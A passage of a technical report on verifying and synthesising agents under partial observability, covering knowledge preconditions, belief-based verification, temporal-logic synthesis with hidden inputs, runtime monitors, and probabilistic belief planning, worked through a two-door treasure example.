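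Moses extends the principle to several agents. Suppose a group must fire at the same moment, and only after at least one of them has received a "go" message. Each agent must know about the message before it fires. Since they all fire together, no agent can fire unless the others also know about the message, so each agent must know that the others know. The same argument applies again at every further level, so the agents need *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about the message, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If the agents' communication cannot produce common knowledge, no program can meet the specification.

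Actions in a fixed order require less knowledge. If Bob may act only after Alice, and Alice may act only if ψ holds, then Bob must know that Alice knows ψ. If a third agent may act only after Bob, that agent must know that Bob knows that Alice knows ψ. For this result, Moses also assumes that ψ stays true once it is true and that each agent remembers having acted.

### Judging choices by the agent's beliefs

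All of these results use a notion of knowledge under which whatever an agent knows is true. A real robot has only its sensor data and the conclusions its program draws from them, which may be false. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore propose to verify something else. In their view, the most crucial point is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice that it believes to be unsafe. With B for "the agent believes", they replace statements about the world with statements about the agent:

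| Type of property | About the world | About the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing bad happens | □ ¬bad | □ B ¬bad |
| Something good happens | ◇ good | ◇ B good |

The method applies to systems in which a separate program makes the high-level decisions and passes them to a conventional control system. This program stores the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. "The agent believes φ" means that φ follows from the stored beliefs by the rules of the programming language, so a model checker can check this at every step. Dennis and colleagues' tool runs the actual program instead of a model of it, which removes one possible source of error but makes checking slower.

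The tool does not need a realistic model of the surroundings either. Dennis and colleagues first determine which perceptions the program can receive, and the model checker then tries all combinations of them. Because the checker covers every combination, a property it proves also holds in the real world, but a failure it finds may come from a combination that can't occur.

One of their examples is a robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors. When it has seen nobody on a square, it records the square as empty and moves on, and when it has recorded every square as empty, it believes that the whole area is. For a version with a rescue task, they give this property:

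> B found_human → ◇( B is_free ∨ I make_free )

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them.

The obvious problem is that beliefs can be false. Suppose a survivor lies under the rubble where the sensor cannot detect them. The robot records the square as empty and eventually leaves. Every choice it made was reasonable given its beliefs, and a proof that it leaves only when it believes the area is empty still holds, but it has left the survivor behind. The cash machine example shows how this differs from Moses's principle. A proof that the machine pays only if it *believes* the customer has credit does not satisfy the bank, because the machine could falsely believe this and pay a customer who has none.

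Dennis and colleagues accept this limit. Their guarantees, they write, concern the system's decisions and not its external effects. They argue that nobody can guarantee the effects with certainty anyway, since this would require a complete model of the real world. A verifier who does build such a model has to make many assumptions, and these end up deep inside it, where users may never notice them. Dennis and colleagues prefer to prove what they can about the decisions and to add any assumptions about the world as explicit logical statements. In the simplest case, the two parts combine as follows:

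> □ B ¬bad
>
> □( B ¬bad → ¬bad )
>
> Therefore □ ¬bad

The model checker establishes the first line. The second line states that the agent is right whenever it believes nothing bad is happening, and this has to be established by tests or an analysis of the sensors and control system. For the rescue robot, that line would have to include the assumption that the sensor detects everyone on a square, even under rubble.

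This is a good reason to separate the two questions, but it leaves the harder one open. The first line on its own can also be misleading. A program that starts with the stored belief "nothing bad is happening" and has no rule for removing it satisfies □ B ¬bad whatever its sensors report. The weaker formula □ ¬B bad, "the agent never believes that something bad is happening", is even easier to satisfy, since an agent without any beliefs will do. Dennis and colleagues' language can express a remedy for both cases because it also has an operator P for what the agent can perceive:

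> □( P hazard → ◇ B hazard )

If the program receives a warning, it must eventually believe there is a hazard. This requirement excludes agents that ignore their sensors, but it does not help when the sensor misses the hazard.

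## Checking goals over time when the state is hidden

A rescue robot that leaves only when it believes a building is empty may still leave someone behind. To get a guarantee about the world, a designer has to state what must happen there and then find a policy that achieves it using only the agent's observations. For the two doors, suppose the monster is awake and kills anyone who enters its room. The agent should never meet the monster and should eventually reach the treasure:

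> □ ¬monster ∧ ◇ treasure

This formula belongs to *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a language for describing how a run must unfold over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build it from simple statements such as "the robot is in the lab", the usual connectives and two operators for time. One is "next". The other is "until": φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every step before it. "Eventually" and "always" follow from it, since ◇φ is short for *true* U φ, and □φ for ¬◇¬φ. Some common combinations are:

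| Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|
| ¬enter U look | The agent looks at some point and enters no room before then |
| □(request → ◇response) | Every request eventually gets a response |
| □◇charging | The robot charges again and again |
| ◇□home | From some point on, the robot stays at home |

The order of ¬ and □ is easy to get wrong. For a robot that should avoid an epoxy floor, Tumova and colleagues write ¬□epoxy, but strictly this only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some moment. The formula □¬epoxy requires it to stay off the epoxy throughout.

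LTL describes infinite runs. LTLf (the *f* stands for "finite") is a variant for tasks that end, and the same formula can mean something different in it. On an infinite run, □◇treasure means that the agent is with the treasure infinitely often. On a finite run, it means that the agent is with the treasure at the last step, because ◇treasure must hold there too and no later step can satisfy it.

In the version of the example with a sleeping monster, dark rooms and no window, visiting both rooms in turn satisfies ◇treasure, but no plan guarantees □◇treasure, because the agent cannot tell which room to stay in.

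### Finding a policy for every input

*Synthesis* is the task of constructing a program that satisfies a formula for every possible sequence of inputs, or showing that no such program exists. Kupferman and Vardi (1997), in *Synthesis with Incomplete Information*, give the example of a scheduler for a printer with two users. The scheduler must never print jobs from both users at the same time, and it must eventually print every job. A run in which nobody sends a job satisfies both requirements, but it doesn't help in building a scheduler, which must meet them for every possible sequence of jobs.

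Kupferman and Vardi then add the requirement that the scheduler must never print a paper by the first user if it contains a bug. The scheduler sees when a job arrives but cannot detect bugs, so it must refuse all of the first user's papers, just as the cash machine had to refuse Alice. If the specification also requires it to print the papers without bugs, no scheduler with this limitation can meet it, although one that could detect bugs could.

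They define a program as a function from sequences of *readable* inputs to outputs, which this report calls a policy and researchers who work with games call a strategy. The specification may mention unreadable inputs, but the program's output cannot depend on them.

### Solving the two doors as a game

*LTLf and LDLf Synthesis Under Partial Observability* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2016) treats synthesis for finite runs as a game. At each step, the agent sets the propositions it controls, such as its actions, and the environment sets the rest, some of which the agent cannot observe. A policy is winning if the resulting run satisfies the formula whatever the environment does.

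For the doors, suppose that door 1 has a window, the rooms are dark, the monster is awake again and the run ends when the agent enters a room. The first task is to turn the goal into an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step. It needs three states:

- *open*: the agent has met neither the monster nor the treasure.
- *done*: the agent has reached the treasure without meeting the monster.
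- *failed*: the agent has met the monster.

Combining this with the treasure's location gives six game states. For example, in (1, open), the treasure is behind door 1 and the goal is still open.

Next, we replace the game states by belief sets. The agent starts in {(1, open), (2, open)} and has three possible actions:

| Action | Belief set afterwards |
|---|---|
| Look | {(1, open)} or {(2, open)}, depending on what the agent sees |
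| Go through door 1 | {(1, done), (2, failed)} |
| Go through door 2 | {(1, failed), (2, done)} |

A belief set counts as final only if *all* its states are "done", so neither of the last two qualifies.

We can now forget that anything was hidden, because the agent always knows its own belief set. The game over belief sets is an ordinary game in which the agent observes everything. De Giacomo and Vardi solve it by working backwards:

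> Win₀ = the final belief sets
>
> Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ together with every belief set from which some action leads into Winᵢ, whatever the agent then observes

| Round | Belief sets added | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {(1, done)} and {(2, done)} | Stop |
| 1 | {(1, open)} | Go through door 1 |
| 1 | {(2, open)} | Go through door 2 |
| 2 | {(1, open), (2, open)} | Look |

The initial belief set appears in round 2, so a winning policy exists, and the last column contains it. Without the window, the calculation would stop after round 1, proving that no policy could guarantee the goal. If we had worked backwards over the six game states instead of the belief sets, both (1, open) and (2, open) would have appeared in round 1 with a different door for each, which is the plan the agent cannot follow.

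For simplicity, we have kept the rules of the world separate from the goal. De Giacomo and Vardi put both into one formula, because otherwise the environment's propositions could take any values. If the formula left out the rule that the treasure stays where it is, a policy would have to work even if the treasure and the monster swapped rooms after the agent looked, which no policy could do.

Assumptions about the distant future don't carry over to finite runs. For the tree that needs an unknown number of chops, one could add the fairness constraint as an assumption:

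> (□◇chop → □◇down) → ◇down

This works as intended on infinite runs. On a finite run, □◇p means that p holds at the last step, so the assumption becomes "if the agent chops at the last step, the tree is down at the last step". The agent can then make the assumption false, and so the whole formula true, by chopping once and stopping with the tree still standing.

### Who decides when the run ends

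On finite runs, it also matters whether the agent has to know that it has finished. Tabajara and Vardi (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, require that, for every sequence of inputs, the run satisfies the formula after some number of steps. Read literally, their definition allows this number to depend on inputs the agent cannot see.

In the earlier example, the agent can only flip a hidden fact, and the goal is for that fact to be true at the end. Flipping it once satisfies the literal definition, because we count the run as ending before the flip if the fact started true, and after the flip if it started false. But the agent never knows which case applies.

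*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) excludes such solutions. In its definition, the agent decides when to end the run based on what it has observed, and the formula must hold at that point for every possible sequence of hidden inputs. The flipping agent fails this test. The game over belief sets also excludes such solutions, since it ends only in belief sets whose states are all final.

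### The cost of hidden facts

The six game states for the doors have 63 non-empty subsets, and the agent can reach only nine of them. Larger problems quickly become unmanageable. A world with 20 hidden yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states and up to 2 to the power 1,048,576 belief sets, a number with 315,653 digits.

De Giacomo and Vardi compare the worst-case complexity of different kinds of specification. Where exponential time appears in an entry below, the bound is exact because the problem is complete for the corresponding class.

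| Specification | Agent observes everything | Some inputs are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton, with all states listed | Linear time | Exponential time |
| Deterministic automaton, in compact form | Exponential time | Doubly exponential time |
| LTLf formula | Doubly exponential time | Doubly exponential time |

Hidden inputs add an exponential blow-up when the goal is specified as an automaton. They do not increase the worst-case complexity when the goal is specified as a formula, because translating the formula into a deterministic automaton already takes so much computation.

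The obvious method does not achieve this bound. It translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, makes that automaton deterministic, and then forms belief sets, and each of these steps can increase the size exponentially. De Giacomo and Vardi save one of the three with a different construction:

1. Negate the formula, and build a nondeterministic automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the goal.
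2. Delete the hidden propositions. The automaton now accepts an observation history if *some* run that fits it violates the goal.
3. Make the automaton deterministic, and swap its accepting and rejecting states. It now accepts an observation history only if *every* run that fits it satisfies the goal.
4. Solve the resulting game, in which the agent observes everything.

In the doors example, the automaton after step 2 accepts the history "go through door 1", because this would be a violation if the treasure were behind door 2. After step 3, the automaton rejects that history and accepts "look, see the treasure, go through door 1". Only steps 1 and 3 can increase the automaton's size exponentially, since step 3 handles the hidden propositions and the nondeterminism together.

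Kupferman and Vardi had already established that incomplete information does not raise the worst-case complexity of synthesis for infinite runs. Their result also covers *branching-time* logics, which can require that something remains possible, for example that a job of the first user can still be printed later, however the users have behaved so far. Hidden inputs are harder to handle in these logics. The program must give the same output at any two points with the same readable history, and they note that an ordinary automaton cannot check this condition. They therefore use *alternating* automata, which can run as several copies on the tree of possible runs.

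Tabajara and Vardi's proof for nondeterministic automata illustrates why hidden inputs make problems hard. In the proof, the agent must write out a long computation that includes a counter with many digits. The specification automaton is too small to check the whole counter, so a hidden input selects one digit at the start and the automaton checks only that one. The agent doesn't know which digit was selected, so it has to get all of them right. Rintanen used the same idea when he made the planner uncertain about which cell of a tape was being checked.

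Worst-case bounds predicted running times poorly when Tabajara and Vardi implemented both methods, in what they believe was the first practical test of temporal synthesis with hidden inputs. The method with a triply exponential bound was often faster than the one with a doubly exponential bound, because it led to a more compact representation of the automaton.

Alon and colleagues still use belief sets but avoid the third exponential. Their method stores one formula for what the agent still has to achieve, rather than a list of states. After each step, it works out what would remain for every possible value of the hidden inputs and joins the results with "and". Formulas with the same Boolean structure count as one belief set, so the number of belief sets is at most doubly exponential.

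Their example shows what this "and" requires of the agent. At every step, the environment sets a visible bit *i* and a hidden bit *u*, and then the agent sets a bit *o*. If *u* is 1 at the last step, *o* must have equalled *i* at some step. If *u* is 0 at the last step, *i* or *o* must have been 1 at some step. Suppose *i* is 0. An agent that could see *u* would know which condition applied and could finish in one step, but an agent that cannot see *u* has to meet both conditions, so it sets *o* to 0 and then to 1. This takes one extra step, but the agent can still reach the goal.

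Their program also solves the game while it builds the belief sets, and can stop as soon as it finds a winning policy. For the doors, it might never need to examine what happens when the agent enters without looking. On Tabajara and Vardi's three families of test problems, the program was 28 to 127 times as fast as the better of two older tools. On problems from a synthesis competition, in which Alon and colleagues hid a random half of the inputs, it was 5 to almost 7,900 times as fast. Most of the gain came from the new representation. Solving the game during construction made the program only 1.2 to 5 times as fast on most families, and 17 times as fast on one.

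### Why the agent always has a next action

A policy assigns an action to each observation history, so it prescribes the same action in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart, and the agent knows its next action at every step. If the policy also determines from the history when to stop, as Alon and colleagues require, the agent knows when it has finished. A synthesised policy therefore meets the condition for an epistemically feasible program by construction. It also meets the stricter requirement that the agent must know the remaining program, because what remains is always the same policy with a longer history.

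An ordinary program needs a separate proof that the agent can execute it, because its tests may refer to facts the agent does not know. With a policy, the difficulty is in synthesising it, and a suitable policy may not exist.

The argument assumes that the agent can store and process its history. The agent can keep just the current belief set instead of the full history, but even this set can be large. With 20 hidden facts, storing one bit for each state takes 128 kilobytes, which a modern robot can easily handle. With 40 hidden facts, it takes about 137 gigabytes, and the agent has to update the set after every observation. A synthesised policy often needs far less memory, because it only has to distinguish histories that call for different actions. In the door example, the agent only has to remember whether it has looked and what it saw. But if a restart erases this memory, the agent no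 longer has the history for which the policy was proved correct.

### Several agents with different observations

With several agents, a specification can also state which agents can bring about an outcome. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) has formulas such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇safe, which means that the group A has policies that eventually lead to safety whatever the other agents do. *Strategy logic* also gives policies names, so a formula can state that some policy x achieves a goal when agent 1 follows it.

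The original reading of ATL assumes that agents observe everything. If an agent faces two doors without windows, one of which leads to the treasure, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩◇treasure is true under this reading because in each state some door leads to the treasure. To exclude such cases, logicians require policies to be *uniform*, which means that an agent must act the same way in situations it cannot distinguish. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, lists three properties of a team of rescue robots: they can rescue everyone, they can and know that they can, or they know how to do it. The agent at the doors can reach the treasure and knows that it can, but it does not know how.

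Mu, Motamed and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability*, give an example with a sender and an eavesdropper. When the eavesdropper tries to copy a message, the sender observes the same thing whether the attempt succeeds or fails. A uniform policy must therefore prescribe the same next action in both cases. It can prescribe a different one only after a warning, which the system sometimes gives. Mu and colleagues also measure how observable an event is by the probability that a run with the event looks different from every run without it. They prove that an algorithm can check formulas of their logic if the agents are memoryless, acting only on their current observation.

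If agents remember everything, checking such abilities is undecidable in general, even without chance events. A single agent can replace its history with a belief set, and there are finitely many of these. Belief sets are not enough for a team whose members observe different things, because what agent 1 should do may depend on what agent 2 has seen, agent 2's action may depend on what it expects agent 1 to do, and so on, as in the epistemic planning problems that grow without limit.

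In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) restore decidability by limiting the agents' memory. Each policy is an automaton with a fixed number of memory states, and it updates its current state after every observation. There are only finitely many deterministic policies of a given size. This kind of memory is more powerful than remembering the last k observations. For example, two memory states can record whether a warning light has ever flashed, while an agent that remembers only the last k observations loses this information k steps after the last flash.

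They also ask whether a policy still works when the model's probabilities are slightly wrong. In their example, two companies share a river and either treat their wastewater or discharge it untreated. If the water quality is high and only one company treats its water, the quality stays high with probability 0.75. One company can therefore guarantee, by treating its own water, that the quality stays high at the next step with probability at least 0.7. This guarantee still holds if each probability may be wrong by up to 0.05, but not if it may be wrong by 0.1, since the true value could then be 0.65.

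Berthon and colleagues show that the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ when every probability may vary independently within such a margin. Roughly, an algorithm can guess a policy but must then confirm that no permitted error defeats it. The bound is much higher if any number of unknown quantities can each affect several probabilities at once. Both results are upper bounds, and Berthon and colleagues do not prove that the problems are this hard. The permitted errors concern how the world changes, so a wrong assumption about what the agents observe is covered only if the model treats sensor readings as part of the state.

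### Verdicts while the agent runs

Synthesis takes place before the agent acts. A *monitor* follows an actual run and judges it against a specification as the observations arrive. Bollig uses three verdicts:

- *True*, if every execution that fits the observations satisfies the specification.
- *False*, if every such execution violates it.
- *?*, if some satisfy it and others do not.

A monitor can therefore give a definite verdict only when every execution that matches the observations would get the same verdict. Suppose a monitor checks the goal "never meet the monster". It observes the agent's actions and what the agent sees through the window, but the rooms are dark. The agent stays in whichever room it enters.

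| Observations | Matching executions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Some safe, some not | ? |
| The agent looks and sees the treasure behind door 1 | Some safe, some not, since it could still take either door | ? |
| It then goes through door 1 | All safe | True |
| It then goes through door 2 | All unsafe | False |
| The agent goes through door 1 without looking | Some safe, some not | ? |

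In the last row, the verdict stays "?" however long the monitor runs, because nothing it can observe will distinguish the two cases. The absence of an alarm is therefore not evidence that the agent is safe.

Some specifications never receive a definite verdict, even if the monitor observes everything. For example, if a robot can always start or stop charging later, no finite part of a run can show whether it will charge infinitely often.

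The verdict also depends on which executions the model contains. In one of Bollig's examples, a system gives a normal signal for some time, then either a signal *r* or an error, and after that only the normal signal. The monitor can report that "no error ever occurs" is true as soon as it observes *r*, but only because the model excludes an error after *r*. Similarly, if the model assumes that the agent follows a policy already proved correct, the verdict is "true" before the agent has done anything. A monitor meant to catch mistakes in the policy or its implementation needs a model that allows for them.

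Designers can work out in advance which verdict belongs to each set of states that could fit the observations, so the monitor only has to keep track of the current set. (A component that also blocks unsafe actions is called a shield.) The same analysis shows whether the monitor will detect every error, but detection may come late. In Bollig's machine with invisible errors, the signal that reveals an error always comes two steps after it. In another version, the monitor is certain to detect the error eventually, but there is no upper limit on how long the signal may take to appear.

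## Specifications for noisy sensors

So far, the window in door 1 has always shown the truth, but real sensors make errors. If a look can be wrong, the treasure may be behind door 2 even when the agent sees it behind door 1. A belief set records only which states are possible, so it still contains both states however often the agent looks. To benefit from looking, the agent has to track how probable each state is.

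### Belief distributions

The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). In the version that Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Technical Report: Distribution Temporal Logic*, use, it consists of:

- a finite set of states, with a probability b₀(s) that the world starts in state s
- a set of actions, with a probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′
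- a set of observations, with a probability O(o | s′, a) that the agent observes o after action a has led to s′

Many definitions add a reward for each state and action, as *A Logic for Specifying Agent Actions and Observations with Probability* by Rens, Lakemeyer and Meyer does. Here, a specification replaces the reward.

The *belief distribution* b gives the probability of each state in light of the observation history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new distribution:

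> b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / N

This update has the same two steps as the update of a belief set. The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor O then gives more weight to states that make the observation more probable, instead of only deleting impossible ones. N is the total of these weighted values over all states, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

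For the doors, suppose that the treasure is equally likely to be behind either door, that each look shows the right picture with probability 0.9, and that errors in different looks are independent. Looking does not move the treasure. If the first look shows the treasure behind door 1, the weighted values are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for door 1 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for door 2, so the probability of door 1 rises to 0.9. If a second look agrees, the values are 0.81 and 0.01, and the probability rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. If the second look disagrees, both values are 0.09 and the probability returns to 0.5.

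### Looking until one door leads

Each look multiplies the odds in favour of one door by nine. The belief therefore depends only on the *lead*, the number of looks in favour of one door minus the number in favour of the other, and not on the order or total number of looks. A natural policy is to look until one door leads by two and then enter that door.

We can calculate how well this works by taking the looks in pairs. Both looks in a pair are right with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01. They disagree with probability 0.18, in which case the agent starts again. The agent therefore enters the right room with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. It needs 1/0.82 pairs on average, which is about 2.44 looks.

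For a lead of d, the probability of success is 9ᵈ/(9ᵈ + 1). Each look increases the correct door's lead by 0.8 on average, so the average number of looks is the average final lead divided by 0.8.

| Lead required | Probability of success | Average number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 3.74 |
| 4 | 0.99985 | 5.00 |

Each extra step of lead adds about 1.3 looks and makes an error about nine times less likely. As with the tree, runs have no maximum length, because the looks could keep disagreeing, but long runs are improbable. With a required lead of two, the probability that the agent is still undecided after ten looks is about 0.0002, and it eventually decides with probability 1.

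These figures depend on errors being independent. Suppose instead that the glass is warped in one window out of ten, and that a warped window always shows the wrong picture. A single look is still right with probability 0.9, but a second look only repeats the first. The agent therefore always enters after two looks and is right with probability 0.9, although it calculates 0.988. Requiring a larger lead would raise the calculated figure without making success any more likely.

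### Programs that test beliefs

Any sequence of observations is possible in both states, however large the lead, so under the definition used so far the agent never *knows* where the treasure is. The program "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1; otherwise go through door 2" therefore remains infeasible after any number of looks. The program "look until you know where the treasure is, then enter" is feasible, but an agent following it never enters.

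The agent does know what its looks have shown, so it can follow this program:

```
lead = 0;
while lead is -1, 0 or 1
    look;
    if the look shows the treasure behind door 1
        then add 1 to lead
        else subtract 1 from lead;
if lead = 2
    then go through door 1
    else go through door 2
```

Every test concerns the agent's own count, so the agent always knows its next action and whether it has finished, but if the room is dark, it does not know whether it has succeeded. Under Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions principle, the specification "enter a room only if the treasure is in it" forbids the agent to enter, because it cannot know that the treasure is there. A designer who wants it to enter has to change the specification to allow some probability of failure.

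A programming language can enforce this restriction on tests. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2025) defines such a language, pBLIMP, in which every variable is either observable or unobservable. The paper justifies this division with a game in which Anna tosses a coin out of Bob's sight and Bob has to guess the result. If Bob's program could test whether the coin shows heads, he could always guess correctly. Ordinary tests in pBLIMP may therefore refer only to observable variables. A separate instruction, *infer*, tests the probability of a statement about unobservable variables under the current belief distribution.

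Their main example is a patient who has a disease with probability 0.9. Each round of treatment consists of a dose of medicine, which cures the disease with probability 0.25, and a test, which is right with probability 0.95. The program continues treatment while the probability that the patient is sick exceeds a threshold q. The first dose lowers this probability to 0.675. A negative test then lowers it to about 0.099, while a positive one raises it to about 0.975. After a second dose and a second negative test, it is about 0.004. With q = 0.05, the program can therefore discharge the patient after two rounds at the earliest.

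Gürtler and Kaminski analyse how likely the program is to discharge a sick patient. Their method works backwards from the end of the program, computing the expected value of a chosen quantity. For a loop, the verifier supplies an *invariant*, which gives an upper bound that holds for any number of rounds. This lets them prove that the probability of discharging a sick patient is below q for every value of q.

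The result is plausible because the program discharges a patient only when its belief that the patient is sick is at most q, and an average of such values cannot exceed q. The result does not imply that the program will ever discharge the patient. It assumes that the stated error rates are right and that errors in different tests are independent. If the test always gives the same wrong result for some patients, the program may discharge more sick patients than the proven bound allows.

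### Bounds on success and conditions on belief

A specification for a noisy agent can limit two different things. It can set a lower bound on the probability of success over all possible runs:

> P≥0.97 [ ◇treasure ]

It can also set a condition on the agent's belief at the moment it acts. With b(1) for the probability of door 1, and b(2) for that of door 2, one such condition is:

> □( enter₁ → b(1) ≥ 0.97 ) ∧ □( enter₂ → b(2) ≥ 0.97 )

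Neither specification implies the other, as the following policies show.

| Policy | Probability of success | Lowest belief on entering | Bound on success met? | Condition on belief met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look three times and follow the majority | 0.972 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Look until one door leads by two | 0.988 | 0.988 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with a window that repeats its errors | 0.9 | 0.988 (as calculated) | No | Yes |
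| Never enter | 0 | Does not arise | No | Yes |

Under the first policy, the looks split two to one in 27% of runs, and the agent then enters with a belief of only 0.9. The remaining runs, in which all three looks agree, raise the average above 0.97. A designer who cares only about the overall success rate can accept this. The condition on belief is the better choice if each decision must be defensible, as when a doctor has to justify each discharge.

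If the agent's model is accurate and the agent is certain to enter eventually, the condition on belief implies the bound on success. The averaging argument is the same as for the patient. The last two rows show what happens when one of these two assumptions fails.

*Distribution temporal logic*, which Jones and colleagues introduce, can express both kinds of requirement in one formula. It has *state predicates*, such as "the agent is with the treasure", and *belief predicates*, which compare any function of the belief distribution with zero. One useful function is the *entropy*, which measures uncertainty:

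> H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) · log₂ b(s)

For the doors, the entropy is 1 bit at the start, 0.47 bits at a lead of one and 0.095 bits at a lead of two. The instruction "look until the entropy is below 0.1 bits, then choose the more probable door" therefore describes the policy with a lead of two. Jones and colleagues use a similar rule for an agent that must identify which of three biased coins somebody is tossing. They show that POCTL*, an earlier logic for systems with hidden states, cannot express this rule. POCTL* can only compare a probability with a constant, so it cannot express the entropy or which coin is the most probable.

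Jones and colleagues use their logic for monitoring. Their algorithm takes the actions, observations and belief distributions of a finished run and calculates the probability that the run satisfied the formula. Once the agent has entered a dark room, Bollig's monitor would keep returning "?" forever, while this one would return 0.988 after a lead of two. Later observations can also change the probability that an earlier step went well. For example, if the agent hears snoring after entering, the probability that it chose the right door falls. They left the harder tasks of verifying a policy in advance and constructing one to later work.

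### Robots with Gaussian beliefs

A robot's position is continuous, so the robot's belief distribution over it cannot be a list of probabilities. Engineers often approximate this distribution by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one, which needs only a mean x̂, the best estimate of the position, and a covariance P, which describes the estimate's uncertainty. If the robot's motion and sensors are linear with Gaussian noise, the *Kalman filter*, a standard algorithm, computes the new mean and covariance exactly after every measurement.

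*Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Vasile, Leahy and colleagues, 2016) defines *Gaussian distribution temporal logic* for robots with noisy sensors. Its basic statements have the form f(x̂, P) ≤ 0, where x̂ and P are the mean and covariance of the robot's belief about its state, and it combines them with the usual operators for time. For example, a specification can be "go to region A and reduce the variance of your state estimate below 0.1 m²". The task is to find a policy that maximises the probability that the belief satisfies the formula. Whether the belief satisfies it is random because the belief depends on random measurements.

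Computing the best policy exactly is too difficult, so they approximate it:

1. Pick random positions on the map, and give each one a controller that steers the robot's estimate towards that position and keeps it nearby.
2. Connect neighbouring positions to form a network of possible routes.
3. Simulate each connection many times. Count how often the belief satisfies or violates the relevant parts of the formula on the way, using an automaton that tracks progress towards the goal.
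4. Compute the choice of connections that maximises the probability of success.
5. If this probability is too low, add more positions and repeat.

The controllers are guaranteed to bring the belief close to the next position, but they may violate the specification on the way. The simulations only estimate the risk of a violation, so the final figure is not a proven bound. Vasile and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot, using a network of noisy cameras to locate it. Leahy, Cristofalo and colleagues later used a quadrotor to locate the ground vehicle (*Control in belief space with temporal logic specifications using vision-based localization*, 2019).

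A formula about the estimate does not directly limit where the robot is. *Planning with SiMBA* (2022) connects the two explicitly by treating the statement "the robot is in region A" as true of a belief if the probability that the robot is in A exceeds 1 − α. With α = 0.05, that probability must exceed 0.95.

Negation is weaker under this definition than one might expect. "The robot is not in the obstacle region" is true whenever the probability that it is there is 0.95 or less, so a robot that is in the region with probability 0.9 satisfies "never be in the obstacle region". To exclude such cases, the designer has to require that the robot is always in the *free* region, which demands a probability of more than 0.95 that it is clear of obstacles.

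When a specification requires a robot to be "always" safe, limiting the risk at each step is different from limiting the risk of the whole run. Suppose the robot is safe with probability 0.95 at each of ten steps. The probability that it is safe throughout is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, if failures at different steps are independent, 0.95 if they always occur together, and 0.5 if no two ever occur in the same run. A designer who wants a total risk of at most 0.05 can limit the risk at each step to 0.005, which is enough in all three cases but may be stricter than necessary.

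*Intention-Aware Control Based on Belief-Space Specifications and Stochastic Expansion* (2024) applies similar caution to driving. It replaces each constraint on a probability with a sufficient condition, expressed as an inequality on the belief. The planner can then work with ordinary inequalities instead of probabilities, but it may reject some safe plans. The beliefs are predictions that do not take past observations into account.

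Some planners simplify the problem further by assuming that every future measurement will equal its predicted value. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) does this, which lets the planner compute the whole sequence of beliefs before the robot moves. The planner still accounts for measurements being more accurate in some places than in others, so it can plan a detour to get a better view. But it does not plan for measurements that move the estimate off the predicted path. In the doors example, a similar planner would assume after the first look that the second will agree, since this is the more probable result. It would then expect to enter after exactly two looks, although the looks disagree in 18% of cases.

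### When an agent's certainty is mistaken

In all these calculations, the agent uses the model to update its beliefs, and the verifier uses it to calculate how the agent will behave. If both use the same wrong model, the verifier cannot detect the error. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) therefore keeps a description of the world separate from a description of the agent's beliefs about it. The paper studies *belief programs*, a probabilistic relative of IndiGolog that Belle and Levesque introduced, in which every test refers to the agent's beliefs.

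In their example, a robot on a line looks for coffee at position 2. When it tries to move one step east, it succeeds half the time, and it cannot observe whether it has moved. Its sensor reports coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2, with probability 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, and never elsewhere. But the robot believes its sensor is perfect. It also believes it starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, when in fact it starts at 0 or further west. The table shows how its belief changes when it moves once and then uses the sensor.

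| Position | At the start | After the move | After a report of coffee | After a report of no coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

After a report of coffee, the robot is certain that it has arrived. One property Liu and Lakemeyer check is whether the robot reaches this certainty within two steps with probability at least 0.05. If it starts at 0, it moves to 1 with probability 0.5 and then receives a false report with probability 0.1, which gives exactly 0.05. If it starts further west, the move leaves it at 0 or further west, where the sensor never reports coffee. The property fails because it must hold for every possible starting position.

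The robot is wrong in every run where it becomes certain within two steps, because it can get no further than position 1. A verifier who looked only at the robot's beliefs would count these runs as successes. Correcting the sensor model alone would help, since the robot would then assign position 2 a probability of 0.8 after the same report and would not stop.

### What an algorithm can decide

Unlike belief sets, there are infinitely many belief distributions. Even the two-door example can produce a new one for every possible lead, so a planner can no longer assume that a long enough plan will return to an earlier belief.

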